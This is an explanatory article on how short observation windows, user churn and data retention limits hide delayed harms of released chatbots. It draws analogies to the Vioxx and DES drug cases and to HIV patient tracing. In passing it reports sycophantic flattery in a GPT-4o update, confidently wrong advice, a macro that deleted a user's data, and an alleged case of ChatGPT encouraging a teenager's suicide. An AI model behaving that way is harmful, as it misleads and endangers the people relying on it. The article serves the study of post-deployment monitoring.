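# How short observation periods distort AI developers' beliefs about the harms of released models

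## What do AI developers see after a release, and how soon?

Post-deployment monitoring is the study of how an AI system behaves and affects people once the public is using it. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test each model (the trained program behind a chatbot) before releasing it, but no test covers everything that users will later ask. After a release, they rely on evidence such as ratings, usage figures, automated flags, complaints and news stories, most of which arrives within seconds, days or weeks. But some effects of a chatbot take months or years to appear, and some fall on people who have stopped using it or never did. A developer who judges a model by the early evidence can therefore misjudge how much harm or good it does.

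In a hypothetical case, a bakery owner named Nora asks a chatbot in March whether she can pay her two regular assistants as independent contractors. The chatbot tells her, clearly and warmly, that she can. The answer is wrong, but it does not harm her until eight months later.

| When | What happens to Nora | What reaches the developer |
|---|---|---|
| March, the same minute | She likes the answer and clicks thumbs-up | A good rating, and no automated flag, since a payroll question breaks no rule |
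| March to May | She stops paying payroll tax and comes back most days with other questions | An active, returning user |
| June | She switches to a rival chatbot that came with her new phone | An account that goes quiet, with no reason attached |
| November | The tax office rules that the assistants were employees and bills her for the tax and a penalty | Nothing |

*Latency* is the time between using a model and the appearance of the harm or benefit it causes, here the eight months between the advice and the bill. The *observation window* is the time after an interaction during which a developer can still see what follows from it. Nora's window closed in June, when she left. Her record shows a satisfied customer and no bad outcome, but it is *censored*, meaning that it ends before the outcome could have appeared. Her departure is an example of *loss to follow-up*, in which people disappear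 from the data before anyone knows their outcome. If the developer surveys its users in November, it will hear from those who stayed, and judging the whole group by their answers would be *survivorship bias*. The developer never had any record of the assistants, who may have gone eight months without unemployment cover.

### From seconds to years

Developers get their quickest signals from automated systems. OpenAI runs classifiers, programs that sort content into categories, on text, images and audio in real time, according to its *Keeping users safe in the age of AI*. Software can check far more conversations than any human team could read, but it finds only what its builders set it to find, and polite but mistaken tax advice, for example, falls into no forbidden category. People who investigate abuse have the same limitation. While some ChatGPT users were losing touch with reality, OpenAI's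 investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

Ratings are almost as fast. Users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down based on how the answer looks at the time, before its consequences are known, and only some users bother to click. Pop-up surveys have a similar weakness. A workshop participant warned that most people will ignore them and the unhappy will answer, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a summary of the workshops that Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) wrote for the US standards agency NIST. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* reports that satisfaction with ChatGPT is highest for personal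 and reflective uses and lower for tasks that need precision, such as images and technical help. ChatGPT may be better at the personal questions, but users can also see at once that a picture is wrong, while advice about a marriage or a business can take a year to fail.

An A/B test gives randomly chosen users a new version of the model and compares their behaviour with that of other users. OpenAI runs such tests on a small number of users before a full launch, and its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists thumbs ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use as the measures compared. Randomisation makes the comparison fair but doesn't lengthen the observation period, so the test misses harms that appear after these measurements are taken. Suppose that one version tells Nora "yes" and the other tells her to ask an accountant first. The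 first version may well get better thumbs ratings. Early signals can reveal a fault quickly when it is visible in the conversation itself. OpenAI recognised the excessive flattery of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o within two days of completing the rollout, although the update had done well in its A/B test.

Figures on returning users take somewhat longer, since a monthly figure needs a month. OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it tracks whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, because a return shows that the product is useful. These figures cover far more people than ratings do, because users don't have to click anything to be counted, but they don't show why people return or leave. Nora counted as a success for three months while her tax debt grew. When she left, she looked the same in the figures as a user who had finished a project or one whom the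 chatbot had badly hurt.

OpenAI has also begun to search old conversations for signs that something went wrong. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how AI judges find conversations in which the user's mood worsens, check whether ChatGPT did something that might have caused it, and group the faults by theme. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain breaches of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In one example, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data. ChatGPT's code removed entire rows, and the user came back to complain after running it and losing the data. Sheahan notes that the fault would have been hard to detect without that complaint.

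This improves on ratings because the evidence includes a consequence. But the consequence has to occur before the conversation ends, and the user has to mention it or show some sign of it. The macro did its damage almost immediately, but Nora's payroll chat ended with thanks, so a search for worsening moods would miss it. The method also covers only people whose settings let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models.

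Human readers see a much smaller share. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked documents that people read real ChatGPT prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* (Ferreira, 2026) put the number of contractors in the hundreds. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, human reviewers also assess whether a subset of Gemini's answers were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. A reviewer who knew payroll law and happened to get Nora's chat could have caught the mistake in March without waiting for a tax bill. When an expert can tell from the answer alone whether advice is good, reviewers can check the answer instead of waiting for the outcome. This helps much less when the harm comes from months of use and no single answer is at fault.

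When OpenAI detects a user who is planning to harm others, it sends the conversation to a small team of trained reviewers who can ban accounts, according to *Helping people when they need it most*. The company may also revoke the access of people who try to use its tools to plan violence, according to *Our commitment to community safety*. A ban may protect others, but it also means the developer can no longer observe that person.

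Reports from users have no fixed delay. Someone has to notice a harm, blame the chatbot for it and find out where to write, and an unknown share of people never do all three. User reports can still reveal a new kind of problem before the formal channels do. In March 2025, for example, OpenAI's executives were already receiving emails from users about strange, revelatory conversations with ChatGPT, according to MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

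News stories and public incident databases usually come later, and the databases rely on the news. A participant in the NIST workshops complained that incidents are "so dependent on news coverage". Reporters cover a death or a bizarre conversation, but not a baker's tax penalty after following a model's wrong answer, even if ten thousand other small employers got the same answer.

Lawsuits are the slowest channel, because someone must first suffer a loss grave enough to justify the expense, connect it with the chatbot and find a lawyer. Unlike the faster channels, a complaint can show both the conversation and a delayed harm that followed it. AI Humanist's *I'll help you with it* discusses the 40-page complaint filed against OpenAI by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself on 11 April 2025. The parents allege that ChatGPT assisted and encouraged his suicide. A complaint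 gives one side's account of one case, so it can alert a developer to a kind of harm but can't show how common that harm is.

### What closes the window

Deleting chats may limit what developers can see after a release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish their rules for consumer chats in *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, *How long do you store my data?* and the Gemini notice, respectively.

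| Company | Ordinary consumer chats | Shorter or longer periods |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Kept until the user deletes them, then normally erased within 30 days | Temporary chats: up to 30 days |
| Anthropic | Erased within 30 days after the user deletes them | De-identified chats for training, if the user allows it: up to 5 years. Chats flagged as violations: up to 2 years, and their safety scores up to 7. Feedback: 5 years |
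| Google | Erased after 18 months by default; users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Chats with activity-saving off: 72 hours. Chats that humans have reviewed: up to 3 years |

Under the default settings, any of the three developers would probably still have Nora's conversation in November, but nobody would connect it to her tax bill. Anthropic would keep the data from her thumbs-up for five years without ever learning what the advice cost her. A retention period is therefore only an upper limit on the observation window, which is often much shorter.

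The limit does restrict what Anthropic can see from business customers. Many people use a model through another company's product, which connects to the model through a programming interface (API). Anthropic deletes what passes through its API within 30 days, with exceptions such as legal duties and special agreements, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. If Nora had asked her question in a bookkeeping app built on Claude, Anthropic would normally have deleted the exchange by the end of April.

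Some firms had negotiated to have nothing stored. In June 2026, Anthropic introduced a minimum retention period of 30 days for its most capable models, set out in *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, so a system that analyses each interaction alone and then discards it will miss the pattern. The company was concerned with attackers, but the same reasoning applies to slow harms, for which even 30 days is too short. Many customers objected on grounds of confidentiality, and Anthropic responded with a scheme in which the customer can store the data, automated systems scan a rolling window of it, and any flags go straight to the customer. This may well catch more misuse, but it also means that the customer, rather than the developer,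 investigates what happened.

Privacy protections also make it harder to connect a user's conversations. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, so a reviewer who reads Nora's question in March cannot find a desperate follow-up in November. Research on usage faces similar limits. David Deming and his co-authors studied about 1.1 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. The HBS AI Institute reports that nobody on the team saw the content of any message; automated classifiers sorted them. The sample left out deleted conversations, users who had opted out of model training, users who gave their age as under 18, and deactivated or banned accounts. There are good reasons for each exclusion, but together they remove people who may have had unusually bad experiences, so even a sample this large can have survivorship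 bias.

According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), ChatGPT has been able since May 2026 to use short factual notes about earlier conversations when a later one raises a serious safety concern. In the company's own tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. The notes last for a limited time and cover only those two dangers. They are meant to improve the next reply, not to find out what happened to the person.

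Some users also switch providers. Gemini lets users import chats from other AI platforms, so Nora could move her history to Google in June. If she asked Gemini in November why the tax office was pursuing her, Google might have both the advice and its result, but the company whose model gave the advice would see no sign of her complaint.

### What practitioners reported to NIST

Developers and outside experts know about many of these gaps. Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025 with people from industry, universities and US federal agencies. Their report, NIST AI 800-4, published in March 2026, sorts monitoring into six kinds. Four cover whether the system works, stays online, resists attack and complies with the rules. The other two, "human factors" and "large-scale impacts", cover its effects on people, where delayed harm would show up.

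Human factors produced the widest range of complaints. Participants wanted to know how people change their behaviour as they use these systems, what they were trying to achieve, and who they were, since the same answer can pose different risks to a child and a doctor. The subject took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues read as a possible sign that researchers have neglected it. Participants' questions about large-scale impacts were more basic, such as how to define an impact. They were particularly worried about incident logs, because a harm spread thinly over thousands of people may be invisible in any one person's case.

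Participants repeatedly mentioned time. Some measurements need long-term tracking, which costs money and requires extra logging. The correct answers needed to check a model often arrive late, cost too much or never arrive. One participant described waiting months for an organisation to approve field studies that were exempt from human-subjects rules, by which time the model may have changed. Others said developers have little incentive or obligation to worry about harm to people.

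NIST AI 800-4 lists what practitioners find difficult, drawing from anonymous, near-verbatim notes and from papers published up to June 2025. It does not measure how well any company monitors its models. OpenAI published its mood-scanning judges and cross-conversation notes after June 2025, and neither tool follows a person's life outside the chat. That would require linking records of use with records of later effects, and Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop argue in *Position* that governments should collect and link such data.

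A review of AI-based health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration found that only 9% included a plan for surveillance after deployment. Some of the others may be monitored without a formal plan. Medicine is the field where one would most expect such monitoring, since hospitals keep records of what happens to their patients. Chatbot developers are in a worse position than the makers of any of these tools because they have no patient records to consult.

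## How much harm can a short observation window hide?

Suppose 10,000 small employers ask a chatbot Nora's payroll question and get the same wrong answer. Over the following years, tax offices penalise 2,000 of them. Only 100 are penalised within three months of asking, and only ten of those tell the developer. After three months, the developer knows of harm to 0.1% of the employers, although 20% will eventually be penalised.

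In general, let p be the share of users whom a product eventually harms, F(w) the share of those harms that appear within an observation window of length w, and r the share of the visible harms that the developer detects. Then

observed rate = p × F(w) × r

For the payroll question, the observed rate is 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.001, or 0.1%. Even if every employer with an early bill complained, raising r to 1, the observed rate would be only 1%, a twentieth of the eventual rate of harm. The developer also can't work back from 0.1% to 20% without knowing F(w) and r, because a product that harmed one user in a thousand, with every harm immediate and detected, would produce the same figure. The formula also assumes that users stay in the data until the window closes, but Nora left before then.

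### Why growth makes the gap wider

Most users of a fast-growing product started recently, so any delayed harms from their use have yet to appear. Suppose that every harm appears exactly L months after use. The harms visible today then come from people who had used the product by L months ago, while the eventual total includes harms from everyone who has used it by now. If the number of users grows at a continuous rate g, the earlier group is a fraction e^(−gL) of the current one, and the same fraction of the eventual harm is already visible. If users double every eight months and harms take two years to appear, the number of users doubles three times during the delay, so only one eighth of the harm is visible.

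Epidemiologists face the same problem when they divide the deaths so far in an outbreak by the cases so far. In an example from *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks*, deaths enter the records three weeks after cases do and the epidemic doubles every two weeks, so the disease looks about 2.8 times less deadly than it is. The error depends on the length of the delay relative to the doubling time. *Estimation in emerging epidemics* assumes an average delay of nine days for Ebola and a doubling time of 20 days, which leads to an underestimate of only 24%.

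Real delays vary from person to person. The visible share is then an average of e^(−gs) over all possible delays s, weighted by how common each delay is. *Delay-Adjusted Age-Specific COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates in a High Testing Setting* writes this as

u = ∫ e^(−gs) f(s) ds

where f(s) is the distribution of delays. If the delays follow an exponential distribution, with many short ones and a few very long ones, the integral comes to 1/(1 + gT), where T is the average delay. For the more flexible gamma distribution it comes to (1 + gTv²)^(−1/v²), where v is the standard deviation of the delays divided by their average. The table applies these formulas to an average delay of two years.

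| Growth in users | All harms after exactly two years | Delays moderately spread (v = 0.5) | Delays widely spread (exponential) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 8 months | 12.5% visible | 19% | 32% |
| 50% a year | 44% | 48% | 55% |
| 10% a year | 83% | 83% | 84% |

ChatGPT grew at roughly the fastest of these rates for two years. OpenAI counted 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, which is three doublings in 23 months. By September 2026 it counted 1.2 billion, growth of about 50% in a year. If that slower rate continued, the visible share of harms with a fixed two-year delay would eventually settle at 44%. But if growth between the published figures was smooth, ChatGPT had perhaps 260 million weekly users in September 2024, so the visible share in September 2026 was still closer to a fifth.

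These estimates are rough because the formula is based on everyone who has ever used the product, while weekly figures count only the people active at the time. The problem would remain even if ChatGPT stopped gaining users, because the same people would keep asking new questions, and each answer could lead to harm that appears only later. If a product gives the same number of answers every month, and harm appears two years after an answer, a third of the eventual harm from its answers so far is visible after three years and 80% after ten.

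Epidemiologists can often correct for the delay. *Early Epidemiological Assessment of the Virulence of Emerging Infectious Diseases* tests the exponential formula on the 2003 SARS outbreak in Hong Kong. Using only data from 19 March to 2 April, its corrected estimate was that 18.1% of patients would die, with a range of 10.5% to 28.1%. The final figure was 17.2%, or 302 of 1,755 patients. But the correction requires knowing how long SARS takes to kill, and doctors had seen enough deaths to estimate that. For most harms from chatbots, nobody has a comparable distribution of delays, so a developer can calculate how much harm a two-year delay would hide but can't tell whether two years is the right figure.

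### What zero cases can prove

If a developer has found no cases of a certain harm, a statistical shortcut called the rule of three gives an approximate upper limit on its rate. If each of n people independently has a chance q of a recorded harm, the chance that nobody has one is (1 − q)^n. This falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After no events among 10,000 people, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate of recorded harm is below about 3 in 10,000.

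But q is the observed rate, p × F(w) × r, not the eventual rate p. In the payroll example, F(w) × r is 0.005. Even if none of the 10,000 employers had complained within three months, the developer could conclude only that the eventual share was below 0.0003/0.005, or 6%. If the harm never appears within the window, F(w) is zero and the rule puts no limit on p. Observing a hundred million users for one month therefore provides no direct evidence about a harm that starts in the second month.

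Drug trials are limited by short follow-up as well as by too few patients. Most of the pivotal trials behind approvals by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enrol fewer than 1,000 people and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. If none of 1,000 patients had a particular side effect, its rate over those six months would likely be at most 0.3%. The developer of a large chatbot can detect much rarer harms if they appear quickly, but it may do worse than a drug trial on slow harms because it often sees much less than six months of what follows an answer.

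Developers cannot use early data alone to distinguish a safe product from one that becomes harmful later. Suppose one chatbot harms nobody and another harms a tenth of its users, always more than a year after they start using it. The two would produce the same records for the first year, so no statistical method could distinguish them, however many users they had. The developer would have to wait or know something from outside the data, such as an early sign that reliably comes before the harm.

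### How far should a clean record change a developer's mind?

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, can be used to calculate how much a clean early record should reassure a developer. Suppose a developer starts with a 20% probability that its product will cause delayed harm. Out of 1,000 such products, 200 would be harmful and 800 safe. If all the safe products and 98% of the harmful ones pass an early check, 996 products pass, and 196 of them are harmful. The probability that a product with a clean record is harmful is therefore 196/996, or 19.7%, only about 0.3 percentage points lower than before the check.

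Now suppose the developer wrongly thinks that a harmful product would pass only 5% of the time. It expects ten harmful products among the 810 that pass, so its estimate falls to 1.2%. The prior belief and the clean record are the same as before, and the estimate falls only because the developer thinks the check is better. If the developer treats a second clean check as independent evidence, its estimate drops to 0.06%, while the correct figure is still at least 19.4%.

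A sensible developer could arrive at the 5% in good faith. Early checks catch many faults, including the flattery in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, and a company that counts the problems it knows about will find that it caught most of them quickly. But that count leaves out the slow harms the company never saw, so the short window also makes early checks look more reliable than they are. The same arithmetic applies to delayed benefits, so it doesn't show whether a product is better or worse on balance than it looks.

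When a product has millions of users, some will usually report problems even if it passes a check. People go bankrupt, divorce and fall ill whether or not they use a chatbot, so a harmful product can pass because the extra cases it causes early on are too few to notice among those that would have happened anyway.

### Cut-off dates in the Vioxx trials

Merck launched the painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) in May 1999 and withdrew it in September 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attack and stroke. By then more than 80 million people had taken it (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026, *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*). The harm was hard to recognise partly because heart attacks are common even without the drug (Berman, 2021, *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration*).

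Merck's VIGOR trial compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to find out whether Vioxx was easier on the stomach and gut, and it was. The article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000 counted 17 heart attacks in the Vioxx group and four in the naproxen group. It left out three more, all in the Vioxx group. Merck said these came after a cut-off date fixed in advance, according to CMAJ, the Canadian medical journal. The *New England Journal*'s editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), replied in *Expression of Concern* that at least two of the article's authors knew about the three heart attacks four and a half months before publication. Including them raises the relative risk of a heart attack from 4.25 to 5.00.

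The cut-off distorted the main result only moderately. The editors' figures imply about 383 further person-years of treatment in each group after the cut-off, with three heart attacks on Vioxx and none on naproxen. The rate on Vioxx was about the same as before, at just under 0.8 per 100 person-years. The cut-off mattered more for patients whose medical history gave them no reason to take aspirin. Including the later heart attacks raised their count on Vioxx from nine to twelve, against four on naproxen. The article had concluded that these patients differed from the others in risk, which the editors called misleading.

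Even without the missing cases, 17 heart attacks on Vioxx against four on naproxen was a warning. The article described the difference as a lower risk on naproxen and suggested that naproxen protects the heart, but Berman points out that it offered no evidence for this theory. That explanation probably hid the danger more than the cut-off date did.

A later trial, APPROVe, tested whether Vioxx prevents bowel polyps by randomly assigning 2,586 people to take Vioxx or a placebo for three years. In *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (2005), Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues counted blood-clot events, such as heart attacks and strokes, during treatment and for 14 days after the last dose.

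| Period of treatment | Events on Vioxx | Events on placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Months 0 to 18 | 22 | 20 |
| Months 19 to 36 | 24 | 6 |

A Vioxx trial half as long would have found almost no difference in risk between the drug and placebo. Bresalier and colleagues concluded that the extra risk became apparent after 18 months, but Vioxx may not be a clear case of delayed harm. Much of the contrast between the two halves of the trial comes from the placebo group, whose event rate fell by two thirds in the second half, while the rate on Vioxx rose by less than a third. With so few events, chance could explain a good part of the pattern.

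In 2006 the journal corrected the paper's description of the statistical test behind the 18-month claim. The journal's statistical consultant wrote that the data could not show that a shorter course was safe (Physician's First Watch, 2006), but Merck stood by the claim. The cardiologist Steven Nissen argued that the two groups began to diverge within four to six months, according to HealthDay.

The 14-day rule was part of the difficulty because 32% of the Vioxx group and 25% of the placebo group stopped taking their tablets before the trial ended. High blood pressure was one of the most common side effects that made people on Vioxx stop. If someone stopped for that reason and had a stroke a month later, the stroke was not counted. The final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), was meant to cover everyone for at least a year after treatment, and it included heart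 and stroke data for 84% of them. Its main outcome combined heart attacks, strokes and deaths from cardiovascular, haemorrhagic or unknown causes. The 2005 paper included 34 such events on Vioxx and 18 on placebo, while the final analysis included 59 and 34, so the shorter follow-up had left out 41 of 93 events.

The ratio between the groups, however, fell only from 2.06 to 1.79. It also changed little over time in the longer data, which are consistent with an early rise in risk that lasts for a year after stopping. A short window can therefore miss nearly half of the harm and still give a roughly correct comparison between two groups, as long as the harm has similar timing in both. The same can be true of an A/B test, but the comparison goes wrong when the extra harm caused by one version arrives later than the ordinary harm in both.

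It is still uncertain how long patients had to take Vioxx before their cardiovascular risk rose. Moslemzadeh and colleagues studied 3,218 British users who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure and found a clear increase in risk only after three months of continuous use. An earlier study of patients aged 65 and over, cited by Bresalier and colleagues, found a raised risk only in the first 90 days. Vioxx was on sale for more than five years, and Moslemzadeh and colleagues also asked when health records could have revealed the problem. They found a signal two years after launch when they compared each patient's use of Vioxx just before the event with that patient's earlier use, and three years after launch when they compared patients with one another.

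### Harm in the next generation, and the usual wait

From the 1940s until 1971, American doctors gave pregnant women a synthetic oestrogen called diethylstilbestrol (DES) to prevent miscarriages. In 1971 the Boston gynaecologist Arthur Herbst and two colleagues described eight young women with a vaginal cancer that was extremely rare at their age. Seven of their mothers had taken DES while pregnant with them, compared with none of the mothers of 32 comparison patients.

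The cancers appeared about two decades after exposure, in the daughters of the women who took DES. Doctors who followed only the mothers would have missed them, however long they kept watching. Like Nora's assistants, the daughters were not recorded as users of the product. Herbst could find the link with only eight cases because this cancer is very rare in young women. Eight cases would not have revealed a slight increase in a common illness.

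Vioxx and DES are notorious, so they can't show how often drugs turn out to have unexpected risks. Downing and colleagues (2017) examined all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. According to the abstract, reprinted in katheride's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*, 71 of them (32%) later had a safety withdrawal, a new warning of the most serious kind, or an FDA safety communication. Only three of these actions were withdrawals. The median time from approval to the first action was 4.2 years. After adjustment for other characteristics, these actions were nearly four times as frequent for psychiatric drugs as for other drugs.

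Those 4.2 years include not only the time the harm took to appear, but also the time doctors took to notice and report it and the FDA took to decide what to do. A side effect that appears within an hour can take years to confirm if it affects one patient in 50,000. The wait also varies with the type of drug. In *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, 36 of 52 cancer drugs with accelerated approval had some safety action, after a median of 2.2 years, but those actions included less serious warnings.

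A 2007 US law gave the FDA stronger powers to monitor drugs after approval. Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, compared drugs approved before and after the change. Among drugs with a safety action in their first five years, the median time from approval to first action fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. After adjustment for the kinds of drugs involved, the overall difference in time to first action was not statistically significant, so the drop may not mean that better monitoring found problems sooner. Both medians also exclude the latest discoveries, because they leave out every drug whose first action came after year five.

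### Where the comparison with drugs fails

Chatbots reach people much faster than drugs do. If ChatGPT harmed one in a million of its 1.2 billion weekly users within a day, there would be about 1,200 cases in a week, whereas a 1,000-patient trial of a drug that caused harm at the same rate would almost certainly have none. Some of the delay in finding a drug's harms comes from waiting for enough patients to take it, so the 4.2 years probably overstate how long a developer needs to find a rare but immediate harm. They may not overstate how long it needs to find a harm that develops slowly.

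Vioxx was also the same molecule in 2004 as in 1999, whereas AI developers replace or update their models every few months, so a version may be gone before its delayed effects appear. Suppose a company releases a new version every four months, starting in January, and only version 1 is harmful, with a delay of exactly a year. People use version 1 from January to April, and the harm appears from January to April of the following year, when everyone is using version 4. On a chart of complaints by date, version 1 would look harmless and version 4 would look harmful. If the company then went back to version 3, it would probably conclude that this had worked when complaints stopped in May, but they would have stopped anyway because all the harm from version 1 would have appeared by then.

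Sorting complaints by the date of use would avoid this mistake when a single answer caused the harm, as in Nora's case. It helps less with harms that build up over months, since a regular user may have talked to all four versions. Someone might start relying on a chatbot for company under version 1 and lose touch with friends under version 3, and it isn't obvious which version the harm should be attributed to.

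Retiring a version limits the damage, because no new users are exposed to it. Vioxx gained patients for five years while its risk was in dispute, but a bad model may have only a few months of users. After a version is retired, the visible share of its harm also rises towards 100%, though the developer may have stopped looking by then. Late evidence of harm from version 1 is still a reason to worry about version 5 if both come from the same training methods, but not if the developer has since removed the cause, perhaps without knowing it.

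## What happens to the estimate when users leave the data?

Many users leave before the observation window closes, and a developer who measures harm only among those who remain may get the wrong rate. The size of the error depends on how many users leave and how much their outcomes differ from those of the users who stay.

Let d be the share of users who leave, a the rate of harm among those who stay, and b the rate among those who leave. Then

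true rate = (1 − d) × a + d × b

The developer sees only a, so the estimate is too low by d × (b − a). If the people who leave fare no differently from those who stay, b equals a and the error is zero, however many leave. Suppose several large employers block a chatbot on their office computers and it loses half its users. The remaining half still give an unbiased estimate, though a smaller sample makes it less precise. The estimate becomes biased when people leave because the chatbot harmed or helped them.

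Here are two hypothetical chatbots, each of which loses a fifth of its users before the developer runs a survey.

| | Among the 80% who stayed | Among the 20% who left | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical case 1: users who are worse off | 1% | 6% | 2% |
| Hypothetical case 2: users whose problem the chatbot solved | 30% | 80% | 40% |

In the first case, some people leave because the chatbot gave them bad advice. The true rate of harm is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6%, or 2%, but the developer measures only 1%, the rate among people who stay. In the second case, the chatbot helps people look for work, and many stop using it once they have a job, so the developer underestimates the benefit.

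### Searching for lost HIV patients

HIV clinics in Africa have a similar problem. Antiretroviral drugs control the virus for as long as patients take them, but many patients stop coming, and the clinics often don't learn whether they moved, stopped treatment or died. Several research teams have searched for these patients.

Holmes, Sikazwe and colleagues (2018), in *Estimated mortality on HIV treatment*, studied 165,464 adults who had visited one of 64 Zambian clinics over two years. The team classed the 28,111 patients (17%) who were more than 90 days late for an appointment as lost, then tried to trace a random sample of 2,892 of them. Health workers searched paper files, telephoned, and visited patients' homes, making at least three attempts for each person. They found out whether the patient was alive in 75% of cases, and 17% of those patients had died.

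The clinics recorded deaths for 1% of all patients. They lost track of 17% of patients, and 17% of the lost patients the team found had died. If the other lost patients died at the same rate, deaths among lost patients add 2.9 percentage points, for a total of about 3.9%. But Holmes and colleagues' main result is a rise in two-year mortality from 1.9% to 7.0%.

The simple average covers everyone on the clinics' books, half of whom had been on treatment for more than three years. The published figure is the chance of dying within two years of starting treatment, when the risk of death is highest. After correction, there were 4.6 deaths per 100 person-years in the first year of treatment, 2.9 in the second and about 1.6 in later years. At the first two rates, a patient has roughly a 7% chance of dying within two years. The simple average is lower because it includes so many long-term patients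 and because many people were observed for less than two years.

Holmes and colleagues used the Kaplan-Meier method, which estimates the risk of death at each point after treatment starts among the people still under observation, then combines those risks. They got their uncorrected 1.9% by censoring lost patients at their last visit, which assumes that these patients afterwards died at the same rate as patients who kept coming. For the corrected figure, they counted each traced patient as also representing a number of untraced lost patients.

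The team never learned what happened to a quarter of its sample. If all those people were alive, the simple average would fall to about 3.2%, and if all were dead, it would rise to about 7.4%. Even the lower figure is three times what the clinics recorded.

The gap between recorded and corrected death rates also varied by location. Corrected rates were about three times the recorded rates in two provinces and eight times in Lusaka, the capital's province. At one clinic they were 23 times as high. Eastern Province had the highest recorded rate, but Western Province had the highest corrected rate. A developer who compares two chatbots by their remaining users could likewise rank them in the wrong order if harmed users are more likely to leave one than the other.

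An earlier study in Botswana found an even larger share of deaths among patients who were lost to follow-up. *Overestimates of Survival after HAART* (Bisson, Gaolathe and colleagues, 2008) followed 410 adults who began treatment at a clinic in Gaborone in 2003. The clinic knew of 29 deaths in the first year and had lost track of 68 patients. The researchers learned through phone calls and home visits that 40 of the 68 had died, which raised the share of patients known to have died from 7.1% to 16.8%. Without tracing, the clinic would have missed nearly 60% of the first-year deaths.

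Half of those 40 patients had died within 47 days of starting treatment, so death was probably why many had stopped coming. Six other "lost" patients were still being treated at the same clinic under different record numbers, much as a chatbot user might open a second account. Once tracing had added the missing deaths, men had a clearly higher risk of death than women. Before tracing, that difference could have been due to chance.

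### Survivorship bias

Egger, Spycher and colleagues (2011), in *Correcting Mortality for Loss to Follow-Up*, turned the weighted average into a chart and an online calculator that any clinic could use. Their worked example comes from two sites in western Kenya that had lost track of 40.5% of their patients. Of the patients who stayed in care, 2.2% had died, compared with 20% of the lost patients whom outreach workers traced. The corrected rate is therefore 0.595 × 2.2% + 0.405 × 20%, or 9.4%, while the usual estimate, which censors lost patients, was 1.7%. Outreach workers traced only 54% of the people they looked for, so the death rate among all lost patients could differ from 20%. If it was 30%, the corrected rate would be 13.5%.

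Anyone who judged the Kenyan programme by the patients still in its care would have thought it more than four times safer than it was, because of survivorship bias. Investors make the same mistake when they average the past returns of only the mutual funds that still exist. Funds that did badly are more likely to have closed, so the average is higher than an investor could have expected when choosing among all the funds at the start.

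Being able to estimate the error from the number of people who left would help a clinic or a developer. Brinkhof, Spycher and colleagues (2010) tried this for five African programmes in *Adjusting Mortality for Loss to Follow-Up*, using earlier tracing studies, and their estimates of first-year mortality rose by between 27% and 73%. In those tracing studies, the death rate among lost patients fell from around 60% where programmes had lost 5% of their patients to around 20% where they had lost half. Presumably death explains many of the losses when few people leave, while ordinary reasons such as moving house or the cost of travel explain more of them when many do.

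Large losses of patients still left more deaths uncounted in total. If 5% of patients are lost and 60% of them die, the uncounted deaths equal 3% of all patients. If half are lost and 20% of them die, the figure is 10%. Many chatbot users leave for trivial reasons, so those who leave may not differ much from those who stay. But when most users eventually leave, even a small difference can distort the estimate.

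### When the missing do better

Lost patients don't always fare worse than those who stay. In *Correcting mortality estimates among children and youth on antiretroviral therapy*, Nyakato, Schomaker and colleagues (2024) looked for 1,720 lost children in the health records of South Africa's Western Cape province, where each patient has one identification number across all public health services. They found later records for 1,310, of whom 3.4% had died, compared with 9.4% of the children whom the original clinics had not lost. Nearly half of all the lost children had moved to another clinic, as Nora moved to another chatbot.

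The low death rate among the linked children is not proof that the usual method overstates deaths. If those children were typical of all the lost children, the weighted average would be 7.9%, and a clinic that used only the 9.4% would have overestimated deaths. But the linked records missed deaths outside health facilities, where most child deaths occur. The lost children had also been on treatment longer, so more of them had already survived the dangerous early months. When Nyakato and colleagues compared six time-based methods, censoring lost children at their last visit still gave the lowest mortality.

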